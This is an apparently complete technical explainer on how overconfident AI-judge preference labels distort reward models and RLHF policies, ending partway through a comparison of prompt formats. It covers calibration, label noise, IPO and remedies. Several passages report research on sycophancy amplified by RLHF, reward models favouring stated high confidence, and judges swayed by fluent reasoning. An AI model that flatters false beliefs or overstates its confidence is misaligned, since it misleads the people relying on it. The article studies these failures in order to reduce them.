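# Handling overconfident AI preference labels when training reward models

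## How an AI judge's probabilities become reward model targets

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use reward models to fine-tune language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody can write down the right score for a response by hand, so the reward model learns to score from comparisons between pairs of responses. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model, the AI judge, makes them. The AI judge is also called a feedback model, a labeler or an autorater.

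An AI judge is a language model, so it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and developers can train the reward model on that probability instead of just the judge's pick. This helps only if the probabilities reflect how often the judge is right. Often they are very close to 0 or 1 even though the judge is wrong much more often than they imply, and the reward model then learns differences in quality that are too large.

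### From two responses to one number

The method goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, and its labelling step has changed little. A developer samples two responses to the same prompt, usually from the model that reinforcement learning will later train. The developer then gives the judge a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a criterion (for instance, which response is less harmful), the responses as options (A) and (B), and an unfinished last line, "The answer is:". Without having the judge write anything, the developer reads the log-probabilities it assigns to the two answers as the next piece of text, converts them to probabilities, and rescales these to sum to 1. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the same procedure at Google with "1" and "2" as the answer tokens.

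Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.9 for A and −2.3 for B. Exponentiating gives probabilities of 0.407 and 0.100. The other 0.49 went to tokens that are neither answer, and the rescaling discards it. The label is 0.407 / (0.407 + 0.100) = 0.80. The label depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities, 1.4, so applying the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), to that difference gives the same number.

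Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list, so Lee and colleagues queried the judge twice for each pair, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two probabilities. If a response gets 0.80 in position A and 0.62 in position B, its final label is 0.71.

The result is a preference label, the probability that the first response is better. A hard label is exactly 0 or 1, and a developer can always make one by rounding a soft label, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines the soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which one could also estimate by polling several people and taking the share who chose the first response.

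Some soft labels are so close to 0 or 1 that they act on the reward model much as hard labels would. These labels are called saturated. For example, log-probabilities of −0.001 and −7.0 give a label of 0.999. Saturated labels are not rare. In the same paper, when PaLM 2-L, a Google model, relabelled popular preference datasets, the labels bunched between 0.95 and 1.

### What the reward model does with the label

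The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. To train it on comparisons, a developer needs a rule that links scores to preferences, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common reward model objective. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two responses and Δ = r₁ − r₂ for the reward gap. Then

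P(first response preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(Δ)

A gap of 0 means even odds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. As with Elo, only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction. The Bradley-Terry model is more a convenience than a theory of preference. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

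That loss is the cross-entropy between the label p and the reward model's own probability σ(Δ):

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

With a hard label of 1, the second term is zero and the loss reduces to −log σ(Δ), the form in most RLHF papers. Soft labels can use the existing two-term loss. Christiano and colleagues, whose human raters compared short video clips, had already defined their loss for a distribution over the two clips, with half the weight on each when the rater found them equally good.

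How large a gap does a given label ask for? The derivative of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(Δ)) is −σ(Δ), so

dL/dΔ = −p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − p

The gradient with respect to the reward gap Δ is the model's probability minus the label, σ(Δ) − p. Training therefore widens the gap when the model's probability is below the label and narrows it when the probability is above. The gradient is zero where σ(Δ) = p, which gives Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds (or logit) of p. The second derivative, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum.

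| Label p | Odds | Reward gap that minimises the loss | Loss at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.01 |

Raising a label from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the target reward gap Δ by 0.98, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percentage point, increases the target by 2.31. A hard label of 1 has no finite target gap, because the loss gradient, σ(Δ) − 1, is negative at every finite Δ.

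The last column can mislead, because a reward model trained on saturated labels can reach a much lower loss than one trained on moderate labels without being any better. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers RLHF in passing, notes that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the label and the model's prediction, up to a constant. That constant is the label's entropy, which is lower for saturated labels and which training cannot reduce.

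The label is the sigmoid of the judge's log-probability difference, and the best reward gap is the logit of the label, so the two functions cancel. In the worked example, before averaging over orders, the target gap is 1.4, which is the distance between −0.9 and −2.3. Lee and colleagues remark that training on AI labels is a form of distillation, and this is nearly literal here. The reward model learns to reproduce the judge's log-probability differences as differences in quality, so if the judge's log-probabilities are too far apart, the target rewards will be too.

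This holds for a single pair. A real network shares its parameters across many thousands of pairs, so it will not match each target gap exactly. When several pairs look alike to the network, the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals their average label. For example, if seven of ten hard labels favor the first response, the target gap is logit(0.7) = 0.85. Hard labels from people who disagree can therefore still produce a moderate gap, but if a judge returns 0.999 for all ten pairs, the average is also 0.999 and the target gap is about 6.9.

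### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which in this setting is the policy, to produce responses with high scores. Left to itself it would drift toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from its starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

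maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the responses. Because the objective subtracts the penalty from the reward, the size of the reward gaps matters as well as their sign. Doubling every gap leads to the same optimal policy as halving β. A test that only checks whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly would not detect the doubling.

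Much of the evidence on soft labels comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π / π₀) + β log Z, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the response under the policy and the starting model, and Z depends only on the prompt. Z cancels in the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can use the policy's own log-probability ratios as reward scores and put their gap straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* shows that with a soft label in that loss, the gradient again depends on the difference between the label and the model's probability.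 A saturated label therefore pushes a DPO policy toward a large implicit reward gap, just as it pushes a reward model toward a large explicit one. DPO results about how well a model fits preferences carry over to reward models more safely than results about how well it writes. In that paper's experiments on a dataset of everyday plans, DPO with soft labels in the loss predicted preferences best on average, but an AI judge preferred its plans to the reference plans less often than it did those of ordinary DPO with hard labels (76% against 83%).

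### Whether the label deserves its gap

A label of 0.99 is harmless if the judge is right on 99% of such pairs. A judge is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a pair of responses, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and "correct" usually means the judge's choice matches a human's. A judge is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

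Three measures recur in this literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Log loss is the mean of −log(probability given to the outcome that occurred), which is the same as the training loss with human choices as hard labels. Unlike ECE, the Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, meaning that on average a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the true probability.

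Suppose an AI judge labels ten pairs with known human preferences. It has confidence 0.6 on five pairs and gets three right. On the other five, it has confidence 0.99 and gets four right. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.99| = 0.095. The table compares this judge with two others that make the same ten choices and differ only in their stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
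|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on five pairs, 0.99 on five | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 on five pairs, 0.8 on five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.61 |

Log loss reacts most strongly to the overconfidence, while the Brier score hardly changes. The single wrong choice at 0.99 contributes more than half of the judge's log loss of 0.80. This loss is worse than the 0.69 the judge would score by answering 0.5 every time, even though it picks the right response on seven pairs out of ten. ECE gives a perfect score of zero to the judge that always states 0.7, even though that judge's probabilities don't distinguish its safer choices from its guesses. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that always answers "cat" at 0.7 on images of which 70% show cats, and adds that some researchers report the Brier score or log loss alongside ECE for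 this reason.

ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries are, which matters a lot for saturated labels. With ten equal-width bins, confidences of 0.91 and 0.999 fall in the same bin, even though they correspond to reward gaps of 2.31 and 6.91.

A judge's confidence can be calibrated against single raters' choices or against the share of votes among many raters. Lee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73–77% between human annotators on the summarisation preferences they used. If a share q of raters prefers the first response, two independent raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which reaches 0.77 when q is about 0.87. On such data, even a perfect predictor would match a single rater's choice at most about 87% of the time, so an average confidence of 0.99 is too high for any judge. Comparing each label with the vote share requires many annotations per item, as Pavlovic points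 out.

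## What near-certain labels do to a reward model

At the start of training, a reward model gives the two responses in a pair about the same score, so its probability that the first is better is close to 0.5. The gradient on the reward gap is this probability minus the label. Labels of 0.99 and 0.6 therefore both increase the gap, but the gradient's size is 0.49 for the first and 0.10 for the second, which gives the near-certain label almost five times the influence on the first updates. Its influence also lasts longer, because when the model's probability reaches 0.6, the gradient is zero for the 0.6 label and still 0.39 in size for the 0.99 label.

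A hard label of 1 adds only 0.01 to the gradient that widens the reward gap, compared with a label of 0.99, whatever the current gap is. This difference hardly matters until the model's own probability gets close to 0.99.

A wrong label pulls hardest where the reward model is otherwise right. Suppose the second response is better, and training on similar pairs has lowered the model's probability for the first to 0.2. A label of 0.99 pulls in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.79, compared with 0.40 for a label of 0.6. A correct label of 0.01 pulls back with a strength of only 0.19, so it takes about four correct labels to cancel the wrong one. Whether those correct labels exist depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong.

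### Errors that average out

Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish 100 pairs from one another, and the first response is better in all of them. The judge picks the right response in 85 pairs and the wrong one in 15, with a stated confidence of 0.99 every time. The average label is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.843, close to the judge's accuracy of 0.85. The target reward gap is therefore 1.68, instead of the 1.73 that matches the judge's accuracy. The overconfidence has almost no effect because the disagreement among the labels already reflects the error rate.

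Softening the labels would overcorrect in this case. If the judge stated 0.85 every time, its confidence would match its accuracy, but the average label would fall to 0.745 and the target gap to 1.07, because the judge's errors would lower the average twice, once through the softer labels and again through the labels that favor the wrong response.

Experiments with random flips broadly agree with this arithmetic. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random share of the hard labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. That slightly overstates the models' robustness, since with 30% of labels reversed they kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The flips also moved the predicted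 probabilities toward 0.5 and improved calibration on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, where ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the reward gap as well as accuracy, using 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy barely fell at first, dropping 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when 10% of labels were reversed. Confident wrong predictions did not become more common, but the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

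*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) hypothesizes that noisy labels need more samples before their errors average out. It drew 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless counterparts, and kept them fixed throughout training. The scaling trend from the noiseless experiments persisted, though with a slightly looser fit.

### Errors that the reward model learns

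Averaging removes errors only if they are independent and centred on the right answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a persistent shift in one direction among human raters survives aggregation, even if each rater works independently. The same logic applies to an AI judge that favours, say, flattering responses.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared the two kinds of error at equal label accuracy. Its student was a logistic regression classifier trained on a language model's internal representations of science questions, with labels from a weaker teacher classifier. When the student could predict the teacher's mistakes from its inputs, it copied them and did little better than the teacher. When the same number of mistakes came from random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When random flips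 were added to the teacher's own mistakes, the student averaged out the flips and learned the teacher's original labels, mistakes included, so it recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy. The labels were classifications rather than preferences, but logistic regression uses the same cross-entropy loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model.

There is good evidence that AI judges' errors are partly systematic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so together they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different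 kind of judge. If several judges make the same mistake on the same text, the cause is probably something in the text that a reward model can also learn.

The harm also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu tested an extreme version of this by reversing 30% of the labels, chosen by reward gap. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, but reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random (44%). A judge has the most reason to answer near 0.5 on close pairs. A wrong label of 0.55 on such a pair would do little harm, but a wrong label of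 0.99 would do nearly as much as one of Wu's reversed labels.

Softening labels shrinks a systematic error but doesn't reverse it. If a judge gives 0.99 to the flattering response in every similar pair, the target gap between the two responses' scores is 4.60. Softening the labels to 0.8 cuts that gap to 1.39, but the flattering response still gets the higher score. The change in size is easy to miss in testing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on graded preferences and found that systematic shifts in the labels barely affected its benchmark scores.

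The size of the log-odds can still affect which kind of response is favoured when a developer averages over several different pairs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts that express a false belief, and compares responses that agree with the belief to responses that correct it. It shows that with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences exactly, the average log-odds of preferring one group over the other determines which group gets the higher average reward. Under weak optimisation, this determines whether the trained policy agrees with false beliefs more often.

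Log-odds give extreme labels a lot of weight. Suppose a judge compares one agreeing response with ten different corrections. It prefers nine of the corrections at 0.6 and the agreeing response to the tenth at 0.99. In log-odds, the first nine labels contribute 9 × 0.405 = 3.65 in favour of correction, and the last contributes −4.60. The average is −0.09, so the reward favours agreement even though correction won nine times out of ten. Softening the last label to 0.9 would change its contribution to −2.20 and the average to +0.15, which favours correction. A reward model that could not distinguish the corrections would average the probabilities instead and favour correction with either label.

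A reward model can also memorise individual pairs. Even random errors then no longer cancel, because each wrong label produces its own wrong gap. Repeated passes through the data make memorisation more likely, and reward models often get worse after one epoch (one full pass). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a related failure on the strongest preferences in its data. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to 0 and the model learned surface patterns, whereas soft labels kept the loss above 0 and improved performance.

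### From the reward gap to the policy

Reinforcement learning magnifies these differences. Because the optimal policy reweights responses by e^(r/β), it multiplies the odds between two of them by e^(Δ/β). If the reward gap Δ matches the label's logit, then e^Δ = p / (1 − p), and the odds multiplier is

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a label of 0.6 multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and a label of 0.99 by 99^10, or about 10^20. If the starting model writes one response a million times less often than the other, a label of 0.6 in favour of the rare response leaves it rare, but a label of 0.99 makes the optimal policy write it about 10^14 times as often as the alternative, even if the judge was wrong.

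If the judge had doubled every logit, a developer could undo the damage exactly by doubling β. Raising β works less well when the judge is overconfident on only some pairs. Bringing the multiplier for a label of 0.99 down to 58 would require raising β from 0.1 to 1.13, which would also reduce the multiplier for a pair with an accurate label of 0.6 to only 1.4.

### Why certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

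*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the limiting case, in which raters always prefer one response to another. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy never writes the losing response. The KL penalty has no effect on this result, however large the developer makes its coefficient β. The penalty's effect weakens as preferences get closer to certain.

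Small samples can make preferences look certain when they aren't. If 80% of raters prefer a response, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data will show a 100% preference. An overconfident AI judge creates nearly the same problem without sampling.

Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the logit. They define a family of objectives:

maximise: average Ψ(p) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

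Here p is the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the logit gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. But the logit has no upper limit, so a tiny increase in p near 1 can raise the logit as much as a large increase near 0.5.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses this by setting Ψ(p) = p. The policy then maximises its probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1. If the comparison policy writes each of two responses half the time, each response is compared with itself half the time and wins those comparisons with probability 0.5. The first response therefore wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is its probability of beating the second, and the second wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5p. The difference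 is p − 0.5, so the odds multiplier is e^((p − 0.5)/β).

| Label p | Odds multiplier with the logit, β = 0.1 | Odds multiplier with IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 million | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9 × 10^19 | 134 |
| 0.999 | 10^30 | 147 |
| 1 | infinite | 148 |

Under IPO, a judge's label of 0.99 has almost the same effect as a label of 1. Overconfidence still matters somewhat, because a label of 0.85 would give a multiplier of 33, compared with 134 for 0.99, and a wrong label still favours the wrong response.

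A developer could use the probability of winning as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. IPO instead trains the policy directly on pairs, as DPO does. Its loss is the squared difference between a target and the change from the starting model in the log-odds between the two responses. For a hard label, the target is 1/(2β). For a soft label, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives (2p − 1)/(2β), and the IPO column above uses this value as its exponent.

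Azar and colleagues ran very small experiments. In one, a policy chooses among three actions, and the dataset contains one comparison for each pair, with one action winning both of its comparisons. At every value of β they tried, the policy trained with DPO ended up choosing that action every time, while the one trained with IPO stayed near the starting policy when β was large. They left tests on language models to future work.

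IPO has drawbacks too. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that with hard labels, IPO gives every pair the same target, which exaggerates small differences in quality and understates large ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss only controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. The loss would not change if both responses became much less likely than under the starting model, with their probability going to other text.

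### Why real gaps stay finite

The gap is infinite only in an idealised calculation with unlimited training. Azar and colleagues observe that reward models trained on hard labels underfit, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. They consider this a reason why RLHF may be more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward model to underfit. Early stopping can help with either method.

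This is partly because the gap grows more and more slowly. Suppose gradient descent could adjust a single gap freely, starting from 0, with a hard label of 1. The gap grows at a rate of 1 − σ(Δ), so the time to reach Δ is proportional to Δ + e^Δ − 1. A gap of 2.2 takes about 10 units of time, 4.6 takes about 103, and 6.9 takes about 1,005. A short training run may therefore end long before the difference between labels of 0.99 and 0.999 matters. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this slowdown because they rescale small gradients. The three-action experiment used Adam for 18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step, so each of its three comparisons came up about 54,000 times, whereas a reward model trained for one epoch processes each pair once.

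Shared parameters also limit the gaps, since an update that widens the gap on one pair changes the scores on others, and conflicting labels on similar pairs narrow the gap again. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so a response with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled may never be reinforced, however high its reward. Shapira and colleagues caution that limited data, model capacity and compute could alter the effects their theory predicts.

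A multiplier of 10^20 therefore indicates where training is heading, but actual policies stop well short of it. The gaps can still be large enough to matter, as with the extreme responses that Bai and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI*.

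## Why judges give near-certain answers, and how to draw out finer ones

A label of 0.999 can come from how a developer asks the question or from how the judge was trained. Changing the question is much easier than retraining the judge, so most remedies start with the question.

### Explanations that settle the answer

Many developers ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it answers. Lee and colleagues had their judge write an explanation of which summary was better, then added the explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". One explanation they print begins by saying that Summary 2 is better. Answering "1" after that would contradict the explanation, so nearly all of the probability goes to "2". The judge misread Summary 1 in that explanation, but the probability of "2" doesn't reflect the other explanations it might have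 written.

If r stands for an explanation, the judge's overall probability of choosing response A is

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

where the sum runs over every explanation the judge might write. Reading the answer after one explanation gives only P(A | r). Suppose 70% of the possible explanations favour A, and the answer then agrees with the explanation with probability 0.999. P(A) is 0.70, but any single reading gives 0.999 or 0.001. Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, so their judge would write the same explanation every time and the other 30% would never show up.

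Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much an explanation narrows the judge's answer distribution. They counted one response as 0 and the other as 1, and took the standard deviation of the judge's answer. If the label is p, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a label of 0.5 and 0.03 for 0.999. RewardBench and MT-Bench are collections of response pairs with known preferences.

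| Judge and dataset | Average spread with explanation | Average spread without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

Leaving out the explanation widened the distribution every time, but GPT-4o stayed nearly certain. Its average spread of 0.065 means its average confidence was between 0.935 (if 13% of its labels were 0.5 and the rest exactly 0 or 1) and 0.996 (if it were equally confident on every pair). The output format may also contribute. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that judges' token probabilities saturate above 0.999 when they answer in structured JSON. It also reports that three Qwen judges were more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones.

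A judge can also take a side on a question that it would call open if asked directly. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) let fact-checking judges answer "conflicting" when a claim had evidence on both sides. On 150 such claims, four judges answered "supports" or "refutes" between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked two of them, in a fresh context, whether the evidence was two-sided, and they said yes for about two-thirds of the claims where they had taken a side. The judges were checking facts rather than comparing responses, but the result suggests that a judge can give a near-certain verdict even when a different question would bring out doubts.

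Reasoning inside the responses can also sway a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared ten judges with and without reasoning chains, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. The chains came from the model that had answered the question, so the study does not test whether a judge should write its own. On one set of factual questions, 23% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, accepted 58% of all the answers without the reasoning and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43% to 19%, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. But when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

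Tu and colleagues then inserted true but irrelevant facts into the chains. This made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false facts had a larger effect. Fluency therefore influences verdicts separately from accuracy. The judges only answered "correct" or "incorrect", so the study provides no direct evidence about their probabilities. But it does give developers a reason to hide the reasoning in factual responses when the judge is weak.

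### Training that rewards confidence

Most judges have been through preference training themselves, which can push their answers toward certainty by multiplying the odds by e^(Δ/β). Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time before training, and A earns a reward 0.3 higher on average than B (Δ = 0.3). With β = 0.1, the odds of A rise from 2.3 to 47, so the model now answers A 98% of the time, even though it has no new evidence about the question.

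*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stated confidence of two models before and after preference training. The models answered commonsense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They used a wide range of ratings before the training but mostly chose the top of the scale after it.

They traced this to the reward models. They made two copies of a response, one ending in a high confidence score and the other in a low one, and tested which copy a reward model preferred. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, preferred the high-confidence copy in 87% to 97% of comparisons, depending on whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response in a pair ended in a high score and the better one in a low score, ArmoRM preferred the worse response 59% of the time, compared with 8% without the scores. A model trained with the implicit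 rewards of DPO had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each pair, so that high stated confidence raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the score of the rejected one. With Llama3-8B as the policy, this reduced ECE on school mathematics problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward during reinforcement learning:

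adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average reward is 1, a response with reward 2 and confidence 0.9 gets 2.8, and one with reward 0 and the same confidence gets −0.8. The policy therefore gains from stating high confidence only when its response is better than average. These experiments tested models answering questions, so it is unclear whether the same training would give a judge better preference labels. Only developers who can train their judge could use this method.

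### Dependence on the order of the options

A judge that favours whichever response comes first can be very confident for reasons unrelated to quality. Lee and colleagues showed three sizes of PaLM 2 each pair of responses in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position twice, which meant it preferred a different response each time. The largest model did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller ones chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. A developer therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming that every judge favours the same position. Wang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation made severe position bias more common.

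### How overconfident judges are

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of responses, one correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence by asking the judge for a number from 0 to 100, by having it answer ten times at temperature 0.7 (higher temperatures make sampling more random) and taking the winner's share of the votes, and by reading the token probabilities. The table gives some of the results, with ECE in percentage points.

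| Judge | Accuracy (stated-confidence test) | ECE, stated | ECE, ten answers | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |

With ten answers, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 47, which is what a judge would get if its confidence averaged about 97%. Its prompt asked for the choice before the explanation, so writing an explanation first cannot have caused the overconfidence. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was far better calibrated, so reasoning does not always make a judge overconfident.

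The sizes of these errors are less certain than the ranking suggests. Several judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, with Mistral-Nemo as low as 20%, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If their scoring counted some inconsistent or unreadable answers as wrong, it would have inflated the ECE. Another table in the paper appears to swap some models' results, which would change GPT-4o's 39 to 36. JudgeBench is also designed to be hard, so a judge may be much less overconfident on ordinary pairs.

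### Reading the answer without an explanation

The simplest remedy is to read the judge's answer probabilities without asking for an explanation first. Sampling a verdict instead would lose most of this information. Several tokens may express the same verdict, such as "A" with and without a leading space, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict before rescaling. Some commercial interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens, so the losing verdict can be missing when the judge is very confident.

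Wang and colleagues compared the mean of the judge's distribution with its mode, the most likely answer. For a direct choice between two responses, the mean is the soft label and the mode is the hard label. They tested four judges in three formats: scoring each response separately from 1 to 9, scoring both in one prompt, and choosing the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of its advantage came from ties, which counted as half a point. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, the most likely scores were equal on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those.

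A developer can also turn two score distributions into a preference label by taking the probability that a score drawn for the first response is higher than one drawn for the second, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose the first response gets 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the second gets 6 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.7. The most likely score is 7 for both, so comparing the modes gives a tie. The first score is higher with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 and equal with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the label is 0.79. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' version of this measure had a mean squared error of 0.096, compared with 0.118 for the mode.

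A finer scale for the comparison itself did not help. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 74% of RewardBench pairs when it had to choose one response, 73% when it could also declare a tie, and 70% when it chose among five levels of preference.

Developers can also ask the judge to state a probability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked a judge for the probability that A was better than B and found an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. Tian and colleagues also found that stated confidence was better than token probabilities for GPT-4o, but it was worse for DeepSeek-R1. Given Leng and colleagues' findings on stated confidence, developers should test this method on their own judge before relying on it.

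### Whether the judge should explain itself

Wang and colleagues also found that judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases when they used the mean. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that explanations generally raised agreement with human preferences:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
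| Basic instructions, with explanation | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, with explanation | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

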